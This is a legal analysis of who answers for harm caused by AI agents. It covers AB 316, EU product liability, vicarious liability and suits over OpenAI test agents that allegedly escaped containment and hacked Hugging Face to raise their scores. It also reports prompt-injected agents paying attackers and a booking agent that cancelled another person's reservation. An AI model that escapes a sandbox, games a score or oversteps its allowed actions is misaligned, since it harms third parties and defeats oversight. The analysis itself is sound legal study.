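Manufacturers get more protection when someone deliberately defeats a safety feature. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic molding machine had a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the molds. The employer cut a hole in the gate because its work didn't fit the closed design, and the machine crushed the operator's hand when it went through the hole. Although the manufacturer apparently knew that the employer did this, New York's highest court ruled in its favor, holding that it had sold a safe machine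 and didn't have to design one that nobody could alter.

An agent developer would cite *Robinson* if a customer had rewritten the harness to remove a working block on deletions. A company that publishes a model's weights could make a similar argument if somebody retrained the model to ignore its safety training.

The decision helps the developer less when the customer only changed a setting. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim go forward against the maker of a forklift whose overhead guard was easy to detach. The employer had detached it, and a falling load injured the driver. A jury could find that a forklift built to work without its guard was defective from the start. An approval setting that the user can turn off in two clicks is closer to the forklift's guard than to the gate with a hole in it. The developer would do better to rely on *Scarangella*, the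 school bus case, and argue that an informed buyer was entitled to turn the setting off.

A seller that escapes a design claim under *Robinson* may still have to warn users. In *Liriano*, the meat grinder case, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable for not warning about the danger of removing a guard, even if the removal defeats the design claim. An agent developer that knows many customers disable approvals should therefore tell them what protection they are losing as they do it.

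California law is stricter with sellers than the rule in *Robinson*. Under the state's standard jury instruction on misuse and modification, a seller has a complete defense only if it proves that the change was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A developer can easily foresee that customers will switch off tiresome prompts.

### Instructions planted by an attacker

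Deliberate wrongdoing by a third party doesn't excuse someone whose job was to guard against it. This limits the superseding cause defence even for prompt injection, where the defence looks strongest because the attacker acts deliberately and often commits a crime. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers employed at a school stole chemicals from an unsecured laboratory and left them outside in some bushes. An eight-year-old found the chemicals and was burned when he set them alight. New York's highest court held that the theft didn't break the connection between the school's carelessness and the injury, because the school had a duty to keep dangerous chemicals away from children.

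A developer that sells an agent to read web pages and make payments is in a similar position. Researchers have published standard tests for prompt injection, and anyone can put text on a web page. If a practical gate would have held the payment for approval, the attack is the danger the gate was meant to prevent. The attack isn't a modification of the agent either, because the attacker only adds text to something the agent was built to read.

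Courts sometimes excuse a supplier when the crime is far removed from the supplier's mistake. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected claims against the maker of fertilizer allegedly used in the Oklahoma City bombing. The bombers had turned the product into a weapon through their own effort and planning. When an agent obeys a hidden sentence, it carries out most of the attack itself, so the case is closer to *Kush*. A developer would have a better argument if the attack had used a wholly new technique that defeated well-designed controls.

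The same reasoning applies to the deployer. A business that lets an agent read email from strangers and also transfer money has created the opportunity for this kind of theft. If a customer's money disappears, the business can blame the attacker, but it will probably have to explain why one agent needed both permissions.

### When an agent's choice might be unforeseeable

The case for excusing defendants starts from the real unpredictability of these systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's statute, accepts that machine-learning systems can act in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee. In one of its examples, designers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned that it could score more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire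 than by finishing the race. The analysis warns that an AI system may someday commit a harmful act that its owner did not want and that cannot be traced to any human design choice.

This argument is most persuasive when a user makes it. A hair salon owner who uses an agent for bookings didn't train it and hasn't seen its test results. If the agent broke into another company's computers to find a free appointment, the owner could honestly say that ordinary experience gave them no reason to expect it. Foreseeability depends on what each defendant knew or should have known, so a court could excuse the salon and still hold the developer liable for the same act.

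Developers know much more. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that people at work discussed what happens when models become good enough to "reward-hack their way through the infrastructure" they use. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as the boat did. After years of such examples, a developer can't say it didn't foresee reward hacking, even if it didn't foresee the particular method.

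A company that knows it can't predict what its agent will try next has a good reason to limit what the agent can do. This answers much of the argument that unpredictability excuses the company when a simple limit was available, but much less of it when no control would have covered the act.

Some kinds of act would still be unforeseeable. A developer might have real evidence of this if careful records from millions of sessions showed that its agent had never tried anything like the harmful act, and no competitor had reported one. Even if a defendant did foresee the harm, a claimant in negligence still has to show that the defendant did too little about it.

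### What California's AB 316 bars

California's legislature addressed part of this dispute with Assembly Bill 316, which added *Civil Code section 1714.46* and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover any agent in this report.

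If California law applied in the PocketOS case, Anthropic and Cursor could not defend themselves by arguing that the agent acted alone, because they developed the AI. PocketOS could not raise that defence against the car-rental businesses, because it used the AI. A company that retrains a model or rewrites its harness could not raise it either, because it modified the AI. Railway supplied only the storage. On a literal reading of the statute, it did not develop, modify or use the agent, so the statute would not stop it from blaming the agent, though the ordinary rules on intervening causes would still limit that defence.

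The bill's supporters had few examples of anyone using the defense. In the best known, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own mistake about discounts. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and rejected it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the barred argument as theoretical, and said that no defendant appeared to have used it in California and that it would probably fail anyway.

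The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom from one of the bill's sponsors, also presents AB 316 as a clarification. The Institute compares AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't escape a lawsuit by blaming the dog. The comparison makes the statute sound stronger than it is, because California holds dog owners liable for most bites without proof of negligence, while under AB 316 a claimant against an AI company must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability.

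TechNet, a technology industry group, had warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The committee replied that the bill removed a defense and didn't change the basis for liability. According to the Institute, Senate amendments later ended the opposition.

### What a defendant can still argue

Subsection (c) keeps two groups of arguments available. A defendant may raise any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may offer evidence on the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". For a claim about a deleted database, the result looks roughly like this:

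| Argument | Allowed under section 1714.46? |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to do it, so we aren't responsible." | No |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm." | Yes |
| "The gate you propose wouldn't have stopped the command." | Yes |
| "You left an all-powerful token where the agent could find it." | Yes |
| "An attacker planted the instruction." | Yes |
| "Our design was reasonable." | Yes, because the claimant still has to prove the claim |
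| "Your loss is purely financial, so it belongs in contract law." | Yes |
| "The jury should assign part of the fault to the agent." | Almost certainly not |

An AI agent has no legal personality, so the wording "person or entity" doesn't cover it. Any share of the fault that a jury might have given to the agent has to go to the people and companies involved.

The hardest problem in the statute is that the defense it bars overlaps with one it allows. A developer can't argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and its best evidence of that may be the agent's autonomy. A lawyer could therefore present almost the same facts as a foreseeability argument.

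The bill's history doesn't settle how courts should respond. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee wrote that the bill was meant to foreclose the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But both committees were analyzing an early version of the bill, and the summary of the April 2025 text mentions no exception for evidence about foreseeability. The legislature seems to have added the exception later, so a court should be wary of relying on the Judiciary Committee's earlier explanation.

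The word "other" in subsection (c) is a better guide. A defendant can raise any *other* defense, which suggests that it needs evidence apart from the agent's independence. Test results, incident records and the state of research at the time would qualify, but not a bare statement that nobody told the agent to do it. On that reading, AB 316 changes little for a well-prepared defendant, but it stops a defendant from relying on the agent's independence alone.

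Whether or not the statute applies, a defendant cannot defeat a claim about a missing gate by arguing that the AI acted alone, because the gate's purpose was to limit what the agent could do by itself.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first suits to test these ideas concern a July 2026 incident that involved no customer. OpenAI agents undergoing internal hacking tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Four nonprofit groups cite the break-in in their November suit against five AI companies. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents allegedly sought data that would raise their test scores, which would make the break-in a large-scale version of the boat race.

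### The LASST complaint

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws. Constantin reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

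The main allegations are about OpenAI's own choices. LASST says the company ran the tests without the classifiers, or automated filters, that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack. The central accusation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports an allegation in the complaint that would matter for foreseeability, namely that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the intrusion began.

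LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, either directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes the order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

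The complaint cites AB 316 and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both "the developer and deployer of the AI". But the statute may help LASST less than the publicity suggests, for two reasons.

The computer crime law covers someone who acts "knowingly". AB 316 removes the defence that the AI acted alone, but LASST must still prove knowledge. Lotz reports that LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The allegation about staff is conventional and depends on the evidence. The allegation about the agents would require a court to treat a program's apparent knowledge as the company's, which would be a large step.

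The other problem is that LASST isn't the company the agents hacked. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where an association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, so the claim isn't hopeless. But OpenAI could still win on this issue without any ruling on who answers for an agent's acts. Hugging Face would have avoided the problem as a plaintiff, but it hasn't joined the suit.

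### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in the same court on 16 November. A state doesn't have to show that it lost money, so this case is more likely to reach the merits. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with a right the whole community shares.

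The complaint centers on foreseeability. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes a passage that dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says this is because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. As in *Derdiarian*, the state argues that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. It doesn't claim that anyone could have predicted the agents' exact steps.

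The alleged facts would support that argument if the state proves them. Smalley reports that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack, and that during experiments it deliberately omits or removes protections that it builds into its public models. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the resulting charge that OpenAI lacked the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public".

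The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and obstructed the state's investigation. These claims could succeed even if a court found the attack itself unforeseeable.

Bonta wants a court order against the alleged practices, the return of money that people and organizations lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The order would probably matter more than the penalties, which could be trivial or large depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

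OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

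Both cases appear to be at an early stage, and news coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in either. Constantin cites a CNBC report that LASST's suit seems to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

### How these suits differ from a customer's lost database

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing. OpenAI trained the model, ran the agents and set their task, so it filled almost every role that Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS divided among them. It can't blame a deployer for mishandling a token or a user for giving a reckless instruction. Design defect and failure to warn also fit poorly, because they apply to products sellers have put on the market, and OpenAI hadn't sold the agents to anyone. A ruling against OpenAI would give little guidance on how to divide responsibility when three or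 four companies each made a mistake.

The barrier that failed was also technical. Fortune (2026) describes a "locked-down internal test environment", which is an enforced control, not a sentence in a prompt. The issue in the suits is therefore whether OpenAI's containment was good enough and whether anyone was watching it, not whether a company may rely on a written rule when it could have used software. A developer that replaces prompt restrictions with a sandbox will have a better defence than one that doesn't, but it can still be negligent if the sandbox has known vulnerabilities.

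Written rules may still matter in either case. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers restrain the models they are testing mainly through prompts or other AI systems. If evidence showed that OpenAI had relied on instructions to keep its agents inside the test environment, the court would face a question much closer to the one PocketOS raises.

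## Forbidden acts: whether an instruction protects the party who gave it

A deployer that can't blame the agent may still argue that its instruction protects it from liability. If it told the agent never to delete data without asking and the agent did so anyway, holding the deployer liable seems unfair. Employers made the same argument about their staff in the nineteenth century and mostly lost. Deployers have a slightly better chance because the rules applied against employers assume that the disobedient worker is a person.

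### Employees who disobey

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's tort even if the employer did nothing wrong, provided the employee was acting within the scope of employment. The best-known case on forbidden acts is an English one, *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862). The company had told its drivers on a card that they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus." One of them pulled across the path of a rival's omnibus and caused an accident. The trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver did this for his employer's purposes, but not if he did it for his own. The company lost both at trial and on appeal.

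Ten years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had decided a more blatant case, *Philadelphia and Reading Railroad Company v. Derby* (1852). A bridge fire had left only one track usable, and the railroad ordered its staff to keep the line clear. A conductor named Jones replied that he would go anyway and take the responsibility. His engine met one carrying Elias Derby, a guest of the railroad's president, and Derby was hurt jumping off. Jones was known for being careful and had never disobeyed an order before, but the trial judge ruled that choosing him carefully did not excuse the railroad, because it was the employer's duty "to select servants who will obey". The Supreme Court agreed that the disobedience was no defense.

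The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned in *Philadelphia, Wilmington, & Baltimore R. v. Brannen* (1886) that outsiders can see what kind of job a worker does but cannot know the worker's secret orders. This reasoning fits prompts well, since the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS could not read its project rules.

The modern American rule is in § 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). An employee is within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. An "independent course of conduct" that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer is outside that scope. According to the official commentary, an employee doesn't leave the scope "merely because an employee disregards the employer's instructions."

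The Maine Supreme Judicial Court in *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024) quoted that commentary but ruled for the employer. A worker at a McDonald's had shouted a racial slur at two customers in the parking lot, and they sued the restaurant's owner for discrimination. The omnibus driver had been competing for his employer's business, but the trial court in *Vargas* had found that the worker's outburst wasn't meant to serve the restaurant, even though it happened on shift and on the premises.

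### Limits on the job and limits on how to do it

Some prohibitions protect an employer from liability. In *Twine v Bean's Express Ltd* (1946), an English court held that a ban on giving lifts limited the scope of a van driver's job, so the employer was not liable to a passenger. The employer was also not liable in *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), where a bus conductor drove a bus a short distance in a garage against express instructions. Under *Canadian Pacific Railway Co v Lockhart* (1941), an employer is liable when an employee does authorized work improperly, but not for an independent act.

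A deployer would therefore like to describe its prompt as a job description. "Never delete data without asking" governs how a coding agent does its work, so it resembles the card in *Limpus*. "You answer questions about bookings and do not issue refunds" looks more like the order to the bus conductor. But if the wording determined liability, any company could escape it by rewriting its prohibitions as job descriptions.

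The agent's permissions are probably better evidence of what its job was. If the deployer connected a refund tool, a court could reasonably find that refunds were part of the work, whatever the prompt said. The older American rules that the Maine court set out give this some support. Their factors for deciding the scope of employment include whether the employer supplied the instrument that did the harm and whether the employer had reason to expect the act. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reproduces the same rules, under which a forbidden act may still be within that scope.

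### Private limits and apparent authority

Scope of employment matters for torts. The equivalent for contracts is authority, the power to bind the principal (the party on whose behalf someone acts). An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, so an express prohibition reduces that authority.

Under § 2.03, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". If a shop's owner privately forbids the manager to place orders above $5,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can probably still enforce a $7,000 order, because the owner made this person the manager and shop managers ordinarily place such orders. The manager's own assurance of authority would not be enough, because the supplier's belief has to come from something the owner did.

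A limit set in a prompt is about as private as a limit can be. The agent can learn from the prompt what its principal wants, but a supplier can't see it unless the deployer shares it.

### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

The first obstacle is that a legal agent has to be a person. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, and software can't agree to anything in that sense. Under comment e to § 1.04, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, and its malfunctions, even unanticipated ones, have the same legal consequences as those of any other instrument.

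*Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about software that screens job applicants, doesn't remove this obstacle. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case significant because the court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used its software. But Workday is a company, so the ruling does not establish that a program can be a legal agent.

Treating the program as an instrument gives deployers only limited protection. An order that a company's purchasing software sends then counts as the company's own order. The deployer is better off in tort, because an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if it chose the employee well, while the owner of a tool is usually liable only for its own carelessness. A business that chose a well-tested agent and restricted its access might therefore defeat a claim that it would have lost if an employee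 had done the same thing.

The second obstacle is the wording of § 7.07, which makes an employer liable for "a tort committed by its employee". A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. Read literally, the section does not make a deployer vicariously liable for what its agent does.

The purpose test is awkward too, since it depends on what the employee intended. A court could instead ask whether the act was a step in the assigned task, which would put most violations within scope. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, agents that broke a rule most often cited the user's goal, which makes their cases similar to the omnibus driver's. Prompt injection is harder because an agent that sends money to an attacker is carrying out the attacker's task. A court that applied this test strictly could find the payment outside the scope, and the claimant would then have to prove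 that the deployer itself was negligent.

It is also debatable whether a deployer controls an agent the way an employer controls an employee. The deployer writes the prompt, grants the permissions and can stop the agent, but the model developer's training determines much of how the agent responds. A small business that rents an agent could argue that it is more like the customer of an independent contractor, and customers generally aren't liable for a contractor's torts.

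The duty to choose obedient workers applies fairly well to AI agents, though. Some of the models that Lee and colleagues tested broke rules far more often than others, so it matters which model a deployer chooses.

### Judging the act without making software a person

A court still doesn't have to accept "software can't commit a tort" as a complete answer, because negligence doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. *Law-Following AI* (2025) describes agents as able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and a court could use the same comparison. If a careful engineer would not have deleted a storage volume on a guess, the agent's deletion fell below the standard of care.

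The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose something similar in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Where a rule depends on intention, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to meet a standard of reasonableness. Responsibility would always rest with those people rather than the program.

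Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law is sometimes more lenient with people. Someone who makes a false statement while criticizing a politician is liable only if they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this leniency to programs, which have no liberty to protect and aren't frightened by lawsuits.

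Ayres and Balkin leave unclear whether a deployer that took reasonable care is liable for its agent's acts. They compare a user's responsibility with that of a principal, who answers for an agent's acts regardless of personal fault. But they also speak of holding companies to reasonable care, and a company that met that standard would not be liable. Suppose a business chose a good model and added sensible gates, but its agent still lost a customer's data through an act that would have been careless in an employee. The business would be liable under the first approach and probably not under the second. They also write that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, which favors the first approach.

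That principle is the best argument for extending vicarious liability to agents. Without that extension, a company could reduce what it owes to injured outsiders by replacing its staff with software, and the outsiders would gain nothing in exchange. The argument is weaker against an individual who uses an agent for errands and never employed anyone.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A deployer could use the same reasoning. In the same article, Anat Lior, another law professor, points out that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, such as a self-driving car running a red light, without looking inside the system.

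Several legal scholars reach a similar position by different arguments. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to people, without giving AI legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use an AI system's observable behavior and safety features as evidence of human fault.

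Making the agent itself a legal person would not help an injured outsider much, because an agent with no officers and no money would be a useless defendant. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officers whom a court can question, prosecute or replace.

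Mukherjee and Chang also mention a Roman rule that gave some weight to what the principal had authorized. Masters could give enslaved people a fund to trade with. A master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, but liability for other dealings connected with the fund was limited to the fund's value. A legislature could similarly cap a deployer's liability at the budget it had given its agent, but the loss from a deleted database can far exceed that budget.

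Under current law, a deployer risks liability in contract, while its liability in tort is uncertain. California's AB 316 prevents the deployer from arguing that the agent acted alone, but doesn't make the deployer vicariously liable. A court that isn't ready to treat software as an employee can still consider whether the deployer itself was careless, and a written rule would then count as some evidence of care.

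### Air Canada's chatbot

The most cited case on this subject, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), avoided most of these problems. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers who had already traveled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

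The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and the false statement as the airline's own, so it did not have to decide whether software can be an employee or commit a tort.

There was no evidence that Air Canada had instructed the chatbot not to promise refunds, and the company didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. But the ruling is still relevant to private instructions. The correct policy was one click away, and the tribunal held that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. If a limit that Moffatt could have read didn't protect the airline, a hidden limit in the chatbot's prompt would probably not have protected it either.

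The decision is weak authority, however. Hedley (2024), in a message to other academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not identify what the airline should have done differently. That comes close to holding a company strictly liable for whatever its chatbot tells customers, and a higher court would probably want more explanation. The reasoning also covers only statements to customers, so a court would have to extend it considerably to apply it to an agent that deletes a stranger's data.

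### The Australian gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had exploited flaws in a gym's booking system. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the user, identified only as Andrew, was running OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model. Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) that the agent first booked him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. Andrew then asked it to move him up a waitlist. The agent found that the system didn't check who was canceling a reservation and removed the person in first place, moving Andrew from fourth to third. He asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't.

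Much of the detail comes from the agent's own messages, which are weak evidence of its reasons. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes the agent as acting autonomously. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote more carefully that the agent achieved what the user had requested, but in an unintended way he had not explicitly approved.

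These accounts include no instruction to leave other people's reservations alone, so Andrew could say only that he never asked for what the agent did. Even if he had also typed "don't touch anyone else's booking", the act would probably still have been within the scope of employment under the American rules for employees. Removing someone who is ahead in a queue is an improper way of moving up it, much as blocking a rival was an improper way of winning passengers. The best counterargument is that the act may have been a computer crime, and serious criminality is one of the older factors that weigh against scope.

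Andrew's attempt to undo the cancellation also helps him on ratification, the doctrine that someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act can become responsible for it afterwards. He tried to give this benefit back. His argument would be weaker for the earlier bookings if he kept them knowing how the agent had obtained them.

The Next Web names Andrew, the developers of OpenClaw, Anthropic and the gym as possible defendants. The displaced customer lost a place in a queue, which is worth very little and may not count as a legal injury. The gym would have a more recognizable complaint of unauthorized access to its system, although a defendant would point out that the system had no check to bypass.

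A user's permission may not bind the website either. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. The customers had agreed to the access but Amazon had not, and the court found that Amazon was likely to win under computer crime laws. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the lower court's reasoning survives, a user's instructions, whether they allow or forbid an act, will not decide what the agent's developer owes the website's owner.

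### A purchase above the written limit

A hypothetical company gives its purchasing agent a written limit of $5,000 per order. The agent orders $18,000 of packaging printed with the company's logo. The supplier prints it and sends an invoice, and the company replies that the agent had no authority.

The company can't easily object that no human agreed to the order. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The statute doesn't settle whether an order above a private limit binds the buyer, so a court would probably turn to something like apparent authority, or treat the order as the company's own. The answer would depend on what the supplier could reasonably believe:

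| The supplier's position | Is the company bound? |
|---|---|
| It had filled similar orders from the same account, and nobody mentioned a limit | Probably |
| The company's account form stated the $5,000 limit | Probably not |
| The order was for twenty times as much packaging as the company had ever bought | Doubtful, since a reasonable supplier would have checked |
| It didn't know that the agent was buying for this company | Probably, if the order would have looked normal coming from the company |

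Finally, under § 2.06(2), a hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that cut an agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably expect.

The company could have protected itself by telling the supplier about the limit or by giving the agent a payment card that declines anything above $5,000. If the supplier requires payment before printing, the card prevents the loss whatever the supplier believes. A company that learns of the order and uses the packaging without objecting will probably have ratified the purchase.

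### The deployer's claim against the developer

After the company has paid the supplier, the instruction can help it recover the money. Under § 8.09, a human agent has a duty to obey the principal's lawful instructions, so the company could demand compensation from an employee who ignored the limit. It can't demand compensation from software, so it has to find a claim against the agent's developer. The written limit helps prove that the agent did something the company had forbidden.

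A customer whose agent breaks a rule would need to show a broken promise, a defective design or an inadequate warning to hold the developer liable. The developer may not have promised that the agent would follow the customer's rules. Cursor, for example, tells customers that rules are suggestions, and a developer with similar terms has made no such promise.

If the company can use $6,000 of the packaging and has to throw the rest away, it loses $12,000. A tort claim for that sum would probably fail under the economic loss rule, so the company would have to rely on its contract with the developer. If the contract caps damages at the past year's fees, and those were $2,400, the company still loses at least $9,600 even if it wins.

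For this reason, Frankfurt Kurnit expects many early disputes about agents to be between businesses and their AI vendors. A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask the vendor to cover the cost of unauthorized acts. The vendor can ask for a cap on damages or make human approval of the agent's actions a condition of the contract. These terms don't bind third parties such as consumers and regulators, so the packaging supplier can still collect its $18,000 from the company.

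The same distinction between two disputes applies to PocketOS. Its rule against guessing might help show Cursor what PocketOS expected from the agent, but it would do little against a car-rental business suing over a service PocketOS had promised. A company that breaks a contract usually can't excuse itself by pointing to an instruction that its own staff or software ignored, so the rental business may not need to rely on vicarious liability. Its claim would depend mainly on what PocketOS had promised and on any limit in PocketOS's terms of service.

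## The European Union's product liability rules from December 2026

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles the matter for Europe. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products without proof of carelessness, and Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 adds that it makes no difference whether the software runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud as a subscription. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.)

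The Directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. It compensates only individuals, and it excludes data that people use for work. It would therefore not cover the PocketOS deletion even if the company were based in the EU and the deletion happened after the rules take effect in December 2026.

### Dates and national laws

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026 (Article 2(1)). The original wording, "after 9 December", left a one-day gap between the old and new rules, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive (Article 21), whose definition of a product doesn't mention software.

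The cut-off is hard to apply to agents because their developers keep changing them. Under recital 40, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release on the day of the change. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, Article 4(18) treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Giving an old chatbot the power to delete files would probably qualify, but a routine model upgrade might not.

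The Directive works through national laws, which are due by 9 December, and many countries are late. With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

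In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts there will have to apply the existing national law, reading it in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows. Once a country passes its law implementing the Directive, Article 3 mostly forbids rules stricter or looser than the Directive's.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

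A manufacturer under Article 4(10) is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, sells it under their own name or trademark, or makes it for their own use. Article 8 extends liability to makers of defective components. For the parties to an agent's mistake, the likely result is:

| Party | Likely position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Manufacturer, liable for the whole agent, including defective components it built in |
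| Model developer | Component manufacturer, liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
| Tool provider | Manufacturer of its own software, but not of part of the agent just because the agent can connect to it |
| Deployer | Usually not a manufacturer, unless it built, rebranded or substantially modified the agent |
| User | Not a manufacturer |

Under the rule on branding, a bank that buys an agent from a software company and offers it to customers under the bank's name is a manufacturer, even if it wrote none of the code (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

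Under Article 8(2), a business also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Writing project rules or changing a setting that the developer provided is very unlikely to count as a substantial modification, because the developer will have foreseen both. Retraining the model or removing a confirmation gate from the code might count. A business that becomes a manufacturer this way has a defense under Article 11(1)(g) if the defect was in a part it didn't modify.

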